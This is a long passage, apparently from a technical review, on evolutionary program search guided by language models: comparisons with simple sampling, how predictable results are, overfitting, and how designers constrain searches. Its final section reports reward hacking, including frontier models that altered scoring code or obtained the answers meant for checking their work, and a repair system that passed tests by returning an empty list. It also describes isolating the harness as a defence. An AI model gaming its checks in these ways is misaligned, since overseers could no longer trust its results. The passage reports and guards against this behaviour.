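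Since AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, other groups have built open versions. OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma released in 2025, has the same basic structure of islands and an archive. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends OpenEvolve by requesting several different programs in one model call, to avoid paying for the long prompt each time. It requests more programs per call for islands that have stopped improving and fewer for those that are still improving. Yang and colleagues report better results than the systems they compared it with for the same spending on model calls.

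ShinkaEvolve can use several language models and learns during a run which ones to call most often. A model gets credit only when the program it writes scores higher than both the parent program and the seed program, and large improvements earn much more credit than small ones.

In FunSearch, the language model never changes. The system improves only because its database contains better programs to put in the prompts. Other systems also train the model during the search, using the evaluator's scores as rewards so that successful kinds of edits become more likely. Novikov and colleagues mention an early example by Surina and colleagues, and ThetaEvolve does this with a small open model. Training requires access to the model's weights and more computation, and it could make the model's suggestions less varied.

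Another approach is to let the model do more work before it submits a candidate. AlphaEvolve's model cannot run an edit before proposing it. Course notes from the University of Virginia describe AVO, a 2026 system from the chip company Nvidia, in which edits come from a coding agent that can read documentation, run tests and fix its own mistakes. In seven days, the agent tried more than 500 ideas for speeding up a heavily optimised operation on Nvidia's chips. The resulting code was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading version written by experts.

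### What remains of genetic programming?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that their method can be seen as a form of genetic programming. It still has a population, a fitness score and selection that favours better programs without always choosing the best. Its use of islands also comes from earlier evolutionary algorithms.

The biggest change from genetic programming is that a language model replaces random crossover and mutation as the variation operator. Prompting the model with two parent programs works somewhat like crossover, but the model can combine their ideas without copying whole pieces of code. The search also starts from a program that already runs instead of a random first generation. Users no longer have to choose a list of functions and constants, although they often supply a lot of fixed code around the part that evolves.

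The search also still depends on a score that rewards partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the evaluator can measure how much a candidate has improved, and they exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for ways to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs, because it can improve before another pair makes contact.

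## Is it the evolutionary loop or the model that finds the algorithms?

In most experiments that separate the model's contribution from the evolutionary loop's, the model accounts for more of the result. Asking a model for many programs and keeping the best one often works about as well as evolving them, at least on budgets of tens of dollars. How people formulate the problem also matters a lot. The loop should help most when a solution needs several changes that the model rarely gets right all at once.

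Suppose a solution needs three changes to a seed program, and a model makes each one correctly with probability 1/10. If the model has to make all three at once, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A loop whose score rises after each correct change needs only about 30 attempts, ten for each change. A better model that makes each change correctly half the time needs about 8 attempts without the loop and 6 with it, so the loop hardly matters. The loop also loses its advantage if the score rises only after the third change.

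### Sampling without evolution

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems:

- Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt over and over and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, puts a random subset of those that ran successfully into the next prompts, and repeats this for a few generations.

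Both methods use scores only to choose which program to keep at the end, not to decide which programs go into a prompt. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained few hints, and each had a budget of $20 per problem.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
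| Second autocorrelation problem | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
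| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve on two problems and beat it on two. Sequential sampling matched it on two and beat it on four. ShinkaEvolve did better than independent sampling on the other five problems, so the results don't rule out a benefit from evolution. Many of the differences are small, and Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may explain some of them. Bias against ShinkaEvolve is unlikely to explain them, because Risi works at Sakana AI, which built it, Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, and they adjusted some of its settings to help it.

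The sphere problem is the main counterexample. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while none of the $20 methods got past 438. Gideoni and colleagues point out that models tend to write down an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one, so this problem should reward repeated improvement. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, and ShinkaEvolve, which also evolves programs, did worse here than either simple method. The gap therefore doesn't show that the evolutionary loop was responsible for AlphaEvolve's better result.

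Gideoni and colleagues also tested the methods on practical tasks. On ten optimisation problems from programming contests, each method generated 50 programs per problem, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, each limited to 24 hours, sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. In the competitions, showing the model earlier programs seems to have helped a lot, even though sequential sampling doesn't choose those programs by score.

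### Better formulations and hidden hints

On the uncertainty inequality, a problem about functions and their frequency spectra, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a wider class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482. This human change to the formulation improved the bound by more than ten times as much as the search had.

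Hints in the prompt can also make a system look more efficient than it is. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score, a suggestion to place circles at the corners and edges, and the name of a suitable optimisation library. ShinkaEvolve matched its published score in all three runs with that prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that contained few hints. Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but they suggest that some of ShinkaEvolve's speed on this problem came from the prompt. Comparisons between systems are unreliable if each uses its own prompt.

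### A loop modelled on the scientific method

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested a loop with no population. In each round, a language model had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, change the program, run it and compare the result with the prediction. A second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem whenever progress stopped.

The system wrote an algorithm for finding short recurring patterns in DNA. It scored 0.842 on average across 132 datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the standard tool STREME scored 0.803. Smith then preregistered a plan to test which parts of the loop had mattered, and compared ten versions with independent samples from the same model and prompt.

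Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent sampling. The full version did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required input and output formats, and its previous attempt. So the previous attempt may have helped, but the elaborate instructions didn't. On a separate test, the best program from a loop and the best independent sample scored within 0.002 of each other.

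Smith concludes that this kind of automated research consists of sampling, selecting and remixing what the model already contains. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one problem and one language model. The experiment also didn't compare an evolutionary search with independent sampling on the DNA task, so it provides little evidence about what populations contribute.

### What the edits change

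Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The runs covered six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems, with 100 steps each. A language model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types. People separately labelled a sample of 200 edits, and the model's labels matched theirs exactly on 74.5% of them.

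The most common edits changed numbers in the program, such as a step size or a number of repetitions. But the edits most likely to raise the score were rarer:

- Adding an external library multiplied the odds of an improvement by 3.58.
- Making the program more efficient multiplied them by 1.61.
- Changing the program's overall structure multiplied them by 1.55.

The first figure means that if 10% of other edits raised the score, about 28% of library edits would. It is the least certain of the figures, because it comes from only 104 edits and the labelling model had trouble identifying library edits.

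Ordinary optimisation software can do much of the number tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and asked a language model once which numbers were worth adjusting. They then tuned those numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which picks new values to try based on the results so far. With only 24 evaluations per program, this improved 22 of the 36. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the final best program from the same run, 13 did at least as well. In one run on a Heilbronn problem, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning an earlier program from that run gave 0.886.

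Those earlier programs came from evolutionary runs, so tuning can't replace the whole process. But the result suggests that a user could stop a run early, once it has produced a program with a good structure, and then adjust the numbers with less computation.

On the mathematical problems, the final best program was typically only six generations from the seed, so most of the 100 steps went into branches that contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five steps before. Some of this is harmless, since programmers also undo changes that don't work, but the share of re-added lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

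Pelleriti and colleagues then took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program during a run, and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, and the typical result scored 76% as much as the original. They see this as evidence that the prompt accounts for much of the gain, but a program with that score could still be worse than its parent. The lower scores also suggest that some breakthroughs were lucky samples, which selection can at least preserve for later prompts.

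### Repeated mutation without selection

A model that keeps editing its own output can end up repeating itself. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models mutate a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. Without selection, any loss of variety had to come from the mutations.

The programs controlled an agent on a grid, with rules such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left; otherwise, move forward". In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mutated each of three starting programs with each of 50 differently worded instructions, which gave 150 chains of mutations. Another 150 chains applied GP's subtree mutation to the same starting programs.

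Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs and "skeletons" in each chain. A skeleton leaves out details such as the direction of a turn, so a mutation that only changes "left" to "right" produces a new program with the same skeleton. The table compares GP with four of the instructions, each of which they tested in 30 further chains.

| Source of mutations | Different programs | Different skeletons |
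|---|---|---|
| GP subtree mutation | about 270 | about 143 |
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The first instruction was unusual. Across all 50 instructions, the median chain had only about 10 skeletons, and 87% of chains had fewer than 20. In one chain, the model switched between two programs for most of the 300 steps.

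The choice of model mattered too. With these four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, so a model can vary programs as widely as GP does. But Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction in this test, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

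The experiment measured how varied the programs were, but not whether any of them were useful. It also used a small, specially designed language, so models may behave differently in Python. Still, the results suggest why loops built on language models need ways to keep their populations varied, such as islands and filters that reject near-copies. Independent sampling avoids this particular problem because each attempt starts from the original prompt, although the samples may still resemble one another.

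### A genetic algorithm in place of the model

Another way to measure the model's contribution is to remove it and keep the rest. Researchers at IBM did this with programs that design quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code uses n physical qubits to store k logical ones. Its distance d is the smallest number of qubit errors that can corrupt the stored information without being detected. A good code has a large k and a large d.

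Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, used OpenEvolve to evolve Python programs that propose codes of different sizes. For comparison, they ran a genetic algorithm that altered the same kind of program by changing numbers and loop limits and by copying, deleting or recombining blocks of code. For each search, they added up the largest k found at each of eight size settings.

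| Search | Candidate codes evaluated | Total k |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 80,000 | 299 |
| Seed program | 21,962 | 276 |
| Genetic algorithm on lists of exponents | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm on programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language model, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |

The genetic algorithm on programs beat the language model's total by 47% and evaluated about one-fifteenth as many codes as the model's first campaign did. For these codes, k can be at most n/2, so the highest possible total is 1,080, which the genetic algorithm nearly reached.

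But all of its codes had a distance of 2 or less, so they can't correct even a single error. Researchers often compare codes by kd²/n, which rewards distance as well as k. A code with n = 144, k = 72 and d = 2 scores 2, while the well-known "gross code", with the same n but k = 12 and d = 12, scores 12. In the campaigns used for this comparison, the language model's search found a new code that scores 8 and another that scores 12, but the second turned out to be two separate copies of the gross code. The codes from the genetic algorithm on exponents scored at most 4.

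The comparison is unfair to both searches. The genetic algorithm on programs received no feedback about distance, so nothing steered it toward codes with a large d. The language model's search received distance estimates, but they were up to 12 times too high. To some extent, each search found what its score rewarded. The two searches also used very different numbers of evaluations. Cruz-Benito and colleagues acknowledge these problems and warn against drawing strong conclusions about the model.

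The experiment shows that an ordinary genetic algorithm can improve a score quickly, given a suitable way to represent programs. But the model could make edits that the genetic algorithm couldn't. The best program from the first campaign was only five edits from the seed, and the biggest gain came from a single edit. The model wrote a new strategy after the search had found that the codes with the highest k kept two variables separate. Random changes to numbers and blocks can't produce such a strategy in one step. Even so, its codes had distances of only 2 or 4, so a clever edit didn't make up for a poor score.

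### The 3SUM result

Models have also found important algorithms for problems that don't suit a loop like AlphaEvolve's. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0, and the textbook method takes time proportional to n². The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes time proportional to n³. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and researchers had proved many results in complexity theory by assuming that neither problem has a much faster algorithm.

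*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions. Its algorithms take time proportional to about n^1.9992 for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm and checked the paper's main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out many of its consequences.

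The new algorithm multiplies two matrices but computes only some entries of the result. It starts from a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the steps that affect only unwanted entries. Known translations between problems then turn it into faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and much else.

Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give an easier version with smaller savings. To compute p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, they add six products and subtract a seventh:

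(x₁ + p₁)(y₁ + q₁) + (x₂ − p₁)y₁ + (x₁ + p₂)(y₂ + q₂) + (x₂ − p₂)y₂ + x₁(y₃ − q₁ − q₂) + x₂y₃ − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

For example, let p₁ = 2, p₂ = 5, q₁ = 3 and q₂ = 4, so the answer should be 6 + 20 = 26. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and every y equal to 1, the formula gives 12 + 0 + 30 − 3 − 6 + 2 − 9 = 26. Any other values of x and y would give the same answer.

Each entry uses seven products instead of two, but the x and y values can be anything, so Karingula and Lovett choose them to let many entries share the first six. If 81 entries share each of these six products, an entry needs only 6/81, or about 0.07, shared products on average, plus one of its own, for a total of about 1.07 instead of 2. The algorithm also skips the seventh product for every unwanted entry, and it repeats the method on smaller and smaller blocks of the matrices.

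An evaluator that timed programs could never have guided a search to this result. Even ignoring overhead, n^1.9992 is half as large as n² only when n reaches about 10³⁷⁶. The evidence that the algorithm is faster is a proof, and an unfinished proof is hard to score usefully. So a model can find a major algorithm without the steady partial credit that FunSearch relied on.

The discovery still drew on known ideas, which Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve was best at combining. Coppersmith's method and the identity behind it date from the early 1980s. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. We also can't infer from one success how often a model would fail on problems of this kind.

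### What selection still contributes

Even independent sampling uses selection once, when it picks the best program at the end, and this step is essential when most samples are poor. AlphaCode, for example, needed tests to filter its million samples. The experiments with simple methods therefore don't show that the evaluator matters less.

There is also fairly good evidence that including earlier attempts in the prompt helps. Sequential sampling had a better average rank than independent sampling on the nine mathematical problems and did much better in the machine-learning competitions. Smith's best loop also showed the model its last attempt. Neither result required a complicated way of choosing parents.

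It is less clear how much a loop gains by choosing high-scoring parents. ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling differ in many ways besides selection, including how they edit programs and which models they call, so comparing their results doesn't isolate its effect. Novikov and colleagues tested evolution more directly by removing it from AlphaEvolve and giving the model the same initial program every time. The results were worse on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. This is evidence that the loop helps, but it covers only two tasks, and without evolution the model also no longer saw earlier programs.

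Selection can do harm when the score measures quality poorly. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost about the same amount despite a better visible score. Gideoni and colleagues found a similar problem with noisy scores when they evolved agent scaffolds.

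Most of these experiments were also small. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger budgets, and cite later work in which a very simple loop, costing hundreds of dollars per experiment, was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving theorems. But AlphaEvolve reached 0.961 on the second autocorrelation problem after a longer run, while none of the $20 methods got above 0.8955. Nobody has published what independent sampling would achieve on that problem with AlphaEvolve's full budget and the same expert help.

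## Can we predict what an automatic search will produce?

We can only partly predict what an automatic search will produce. If a search has already run many times on a problem, its success rate is a good forecast for the next runs. The kind of algorithm it will find is harder to predict, and a high test score is often a poor guide to how that algorithm will behave on other inputs.

### Will a run succeed?

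If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Number IO, the easiest of the beginners' problems, had a median success rate of 96% in the papers that Sobania and colleagues surveyed. At that rate, two runs have a 99.8% chance of at least one success. FunSearch's 512-member cap set was much harder to find. Four of 140 runs found it, a success rate of about 2.9%. At that rate, ten runs have a 25% chance of at least one success, and it takes 104 runs to reach 95%. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a FunSearch experiment with two million samples costs $800 to $1,400, so 104 runs of that size would cost roughly $80,000 to $150,000.

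The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of p. Four successes in 140 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 0.8% to 7%, so reaching a 95% chance of success could take from 40 to almost 400 runs. Repeated failure also leaves p uncertain, since a search with a 3% success rate would still fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. A new problem has no past runs from which to estimate p.

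The answer also depends on what counts as success. When FunSearch looked for the related sets that raised the bound on cap set growth, all 15 runs beat the previous record. But on the largest problem with a known maximum, only two of five runs found a complete set, which has 3,003 members. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the language model with hand-tuned random mutations, no run got within 240 members of the complete set, even after more than 50 million programs.

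Training a large neural network is more predictable in that its average error on new data usually falls smoothly as the network and the training data grow, so researchers can estimate that error from smaller runs. They can't use this trend to tell which particular tasks the network will learn. Gradient descent was also much less predictable when it searched for source code, where its success depended heavily on the settings.

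### How much do the scores vary?

Many searches return a score rather than a right or wrong answer, and the score can vary a lot between runs. Yang and colleagues ran TurboEvolve five times on each task. On the second autocorrelation problem, using the model Gemini 3 Flash, the final scores averaged about 0.899 and the best was 0.930. The average was close to AlphaEvolve's first result of 0.8962, and the best was well above it. Someone who saw only the best score would expect too much from another run.

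The variation was even larger in *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which evolved programs to land a simulated spacecraft. The best of three standard search methods earned an average reward of 67 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 56.

Bin packing seems much more predictable, with runs that took different paths reaching similar results. In one experiment, all ten FunSearch runs found a better rule than best fit. Their rules used an average of 0.44% more bins than the theoretical minimum, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, while best fit used 3.90% more. *ReVEL* (2026), which has a language model revise its rules over several rounds of feedback, reports a gap of 0.31% and a standard deviation of 0.02 points over ten runs on one set of problems.

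It is also hard to know when to stop a run. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, the best program typically appeared about three quarters of the way through for mathematical problems and about halfway through for programming-contest problems.

### What kind of algorithm will it find?

Searches guided by language models tend to produce familiar code. Without selection, the models that Gurkan and colleagues tested mostly kept returning to a few programs. An expert can therefore often guess which techniques a result will use, such as gradient-based refinement for circle packing, though probably not the exact combination. GP is less biased towards human methods, and its programs are often long and varied, but the user's choice of functions limits what it can build.

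The way a search represents its answers can also favour one kind of result. On a smaller version of FunSearch's set problem, three of five runs found a complete set. All three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of complete sets are. If those three runs had picked complete sets at random, the chance that all three would be symmetric would have been less than one in a million. A short program can probably describe a regular set more easily than an irregular one. The preference for symmetry therefore makes sense in hindsight, but the researchers found it only by studying FunSearch's output.

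Automatic searches surprised researchers even before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which evolution exposed hidden bugs or found solutions that the investigators had thought impossible. Its organisers asked researchers for such stories, so we can't tell from it how often such surprises happen. Networks trained by gradient descent can also surprise people, as some of DiscoRL's predictions did.

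People disagree about when such a result counts as new. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) say that a scientifically interesting idea should explain why a method works, make sense without the code, and help people design other methods. A "mathematical discovery" should also be new and significant. They argue that FunSearch's bin-packing rules don't meet this standard. As far as they could find, nobody had studied bin packing with those particular distributions of item sizes, so outperforming best fit there didn't mean improving on decades of research.

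The cap set results are a stronger example of a search producing something experts didn't predict, because mathematicians had worked on the problem for years and reading one of the programs led the researchers to a better bound. With language models, though, the idea may already have been in the training data, which outsiders usually can't check.

### Can people explain what the search found?

People can read source code, whereas a network's weights are a long list of numbers. The best lander program that Guo and colleagues evolved has 59 lines of Python. It fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than a set limit, which is 1.0 in the simulator's units high up, 0.5 at medium altitude, and 0.2 near the ground. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned the same task with a network of about 10,000 weights.

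A reader can work out from the code what the program will do at any moment. If the craft is falling at 0.8, for example, the program brakes at an altitude of 0.5 but not at 0.7. But the code doesn't show how often the craft will land, because that depends on a long series of such decisions. Guo and colleagues had to run the program to find that it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 60% for PPO, though its average reward was lower, at 144 against 214. They scored each program on ten landings. If the success rates also come from ten landings, the two methods differ by one successful landing.

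Code can also be readable and still work for reasons nobody knows. Herrmann and Pallez, who specialise in scheduling, tried to explain two of FunSearch's bin-packing rules. The first was for bins of size 150 and items of size 20 to 100. It is a list of 11 cases, five of which turn out not to matter. In effect, the rule does the following:

1. If the item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin, use the bin with the tightest fit.
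2. Otherwise, use the first bin that would have more than 21 units left.

Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 65 units free and another has 90. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves 15 units, too few for any later item because every item is at least 20. FunSearch's rule puts it in the second bin and leaves 40, which another item may fill. Over many items, this saves about 2% of the bins.

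The second rule was much harder to understand. It was for bins of size 100, with item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which here is roughly bell-shaped. The rule scores each bin with a formula that involves the squares and cubes of sizes, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. There is no obvious reason why a bin's neighbour should matter.

Herrmann and Pallez made progress only by running the rule and comparing its decisions with those of worst fit, which always uses the emptiest bin. They concluded that, roughly, the rule takes a perfect fit if there is one. Otherwise it uses the emptiest bin, provided that about 20 units would remain, and if no bin qualifies, it opens a new one. The number 20 does not appear in the code, and this description doesn't fully match the rule's behaviour. They note that they would have studied a black box the same way.

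They then wrote their own rule with two adjustable thresholds, one defining a tight fit and the other setting how much space to leave when no bin fits tightly. With the best thresholds for each distribution, their rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's first rule and 0.12% fewer than the second. All their experiments, including the tuning, can run on a laptop in a few minutes.

This is good evidence that the problem had a simpler solution than the one FunSearch found. It doesn't show that people would have found that solution without FunSearch. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing something could beat best fit may have helped. Their experience partly supports the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues had in mind, in which a search produces a program and people extract the idea from it. But for the second rule, extracting the idea took expertise and several rounds of experiments.

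### Does it work beyond the tests?

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five bin-packing rules from language-model searches against five human-designed ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best fit, a human-designed rule, came first overall, and a FunSearch rule consisting of a list of 11 cases came second. Another FunSearch rule won one dataset outright but came eighth overall.

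FunSearch's Weibull rule, which had come within 0.03% of the theoretical minimum on problems like those it evolved for, came last on every dataset. The search had produced a specialist because that was what its evaluator rewarded. The number of items can matter too. Herrmann and Pallez found that the list of 11 cases did worse than best fit with fewer than 90 items, even though the sizes came from the distribution it evolved for. Their own rule also does badly with few items, and its thresholds need retuning for each distribution.

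Showing the model where a rule fails can help. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) gave a model examples of bad performance, explained their causes and had it design separate strategies for different kinds of input. The resulting heuristics' worst-case performance was about 28 times better than FunSearch's, and average performance also improved. A search can also generate its own hard cases. *MOSAIC* (2026) still treats specialisation to a fixed training set as a problem to solve, so it evolves difficult cases alongside the rules.

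In ordinary programming tasks, a search can find a program that passes the training tests by luck. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) measured how often this happened on 18 problems that its search solved. Of the programs that passed every training test, 79.9% also passed all the new tests. The share was 84.3% for the simplified final program of each run and 100% for runs that found a program of the smallest possible size. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) also simplifies the programs that PushGP evolves before testing them on new inputs.

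Short programs that pass their tests are safer to trust, partly because there are fewer short programs. If a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing each of ten yes-or-no tests, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten. Among a million wrong programs, about 1,000 will pass, but among 100 short wrong ones, probably none will.

Networks have similar problems outside their training conditions. Disco103 had them on some unfamiliar tasks, and nobody could have predicted this by inspecting its weights. The difficulty disappears when the evaluator can check the complete answer, as it can with a circle packing, which is valid or invalid regardless of the program that produced it.

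### Choosing the luckiest design

Gideoni and colleagues found a different problem, caused by noisy scores, when they searched for agent scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question. A simple one asks the model five times and returns the most common answer (a majority vote).

The comparison covered scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, an evolutionary system designed for this task. Every scaffold used the small model GPT-4.1 nano and could call it up to ten times per question. The searches selected scaffolds by their accuracy on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with three attempts at each question. The final test used AIME 2025.

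All three searches chose scaffolds that did worse on the final test than a plain majority vote. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two competitions, while the majority votes' accuracy fell by only about 5. When Gideoni and colleagues reran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, they found that the original scores had been too high. With the new scores, ShinkaEvolve was no longer clearly different from independent sampling.

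This is selection bias. A scaffold's measured score is its true accuracy plus luck, so the highest-scoring scaffold probably had good luck. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing a score's standard deviation to 0.5 points would take about 60 attempts per question. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. If a search tests 50 equally good scaffolds with that much noise, the best score will be about 5 points too high on average. This bias and the 5 points that the majority votes also lost, perhaps because the 2025 questions were harder, roughly account for the drop.

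The bias grows with the number of candidates, so a longer search can make it worse. An evolutionary loop may also use programs that scored well by luck as parents. Testing every scaffold 60 times instead of three would take 20 times as much computation, so Gideoni and colleagues recommend retesting only the most promising ones. Retesting the top 20% takes about half as much computation as giving every scaffold the larger test. With this change and a more robust way of comparing scores, independent sampling found a scaffold that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

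### Will a better model find a better algorithm?

Newer models usually do better on average, but the gain on one problem doesn't reliably predict the gain on another. Yang and colleagues ran TurboEvolve with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3 Flash, testing the same number of programs with each. With the newer model, the best result from five runs was better on five of eight tasks and worse on three, though the improvement on circle packing was only about a millionth. On one task that involved speeding up code for graphics chips, the score rose from 1.75 to 2.09, while on another it fell from 3.47 to 3.02. Some of these differences may be due to luck, since each compares the best of five runs.

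Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, looked for better ways to predict results by running 15 models twice on each of eight tasks in the same evolutionary loop. Models that gave better answers without evolution generally ended with better results, but models with nearly equal starting ability could end with very different results. DeepSeek-V3 had the best results after one generation but didn't make the largest gains over the whole run. Models that proposed more unusual candidates did no better overall.

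The best predictor was how often a model improved on the best result so far, which explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's ability without evolution. But this is only known once the search is under way, and a run with many improvements is almost bound to end well. The models tested were also fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For a new problem, a user would probably have to try several models and run each more than once.

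## Can we control what an automatic search produces?

The designer of a search can limit it by choosing the allowed operations, the seed program and the part of the code that can change. When a language model writes the programs, the designer can also give it written instructions. The evaluator's scores then determine which programs survive. A score rarely captures everything the designer wants, and automatic searches were finding programs that scored well without doing what the designer wanted long before language models.

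### What the designer can set

A GP search can use only the operations it is given. If those are +, −, ×, x and 1, it can't read a file or call a library, however long it runs. A language model writes in a full language such as Python or C++ and tends to use whatever was common in its training data, so the designer has to check each program afterwards. For example, the evolutionary system in *The FM Agent* (2025) had to write new low-level code for graphics chips (GPUs), but a program could also pass the tests by calling existing routines in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The researchers therefore checked that the new code didn't depend on those routines. A designer can also bring back part of GP's restriction by having the model write in a domain-specific language, as in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026).

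Classic GP has no seed program, but in LLM-guided search the seed seems to have a lasting influence. In the contest-problem runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program typically ended up about as long as its seed, and in the mathematical runs it was only about a third longer. A designer who wants a certain kind of algorithm can write a crude version and let the search improve it.

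Restricting what the search can edit keeps it away from the scoring code. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), AlphaEvolve can change only a function that proposes the centres of some circles. Fixed code around it, called the harness, rejects malformed answers, computes the circles' radius and returns that radius as the score. The evolved function therefore can't inflate the score by returning a false radius. AutoML-Zero similarly restricted GP by fixing the three parts of a learning algorithm.

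This protection can fail if a running program can reach the harness. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes models that changed the scoring code or obtained the answer meant for checking their work. Running each candidate in a separate process, without access to the correct answers, makes both harder.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve keeps the main idea of a designer's written advice and tries to make the best use of it. They also guided the search by leaving information out of the prompt. When they wanted understandable programs that worked for problems of every size, they showed the system earlier solutions only for small sizes. They think having less data encouraged more fundamental ideas. However, a model can still ignore an instruction.

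### Specification gaming before language models

Specification gaming, which many machine-learning papers call reward hacking, means reaching a high score in a way that the score's designer didn't intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an example from GenProg, a GP system that repairs buggy programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

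An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so it passes such a test. Here is how three possible checks would judge different outputs for the input 3, 1, 2:

| Output | In order? | Right length? | Same numbers as the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
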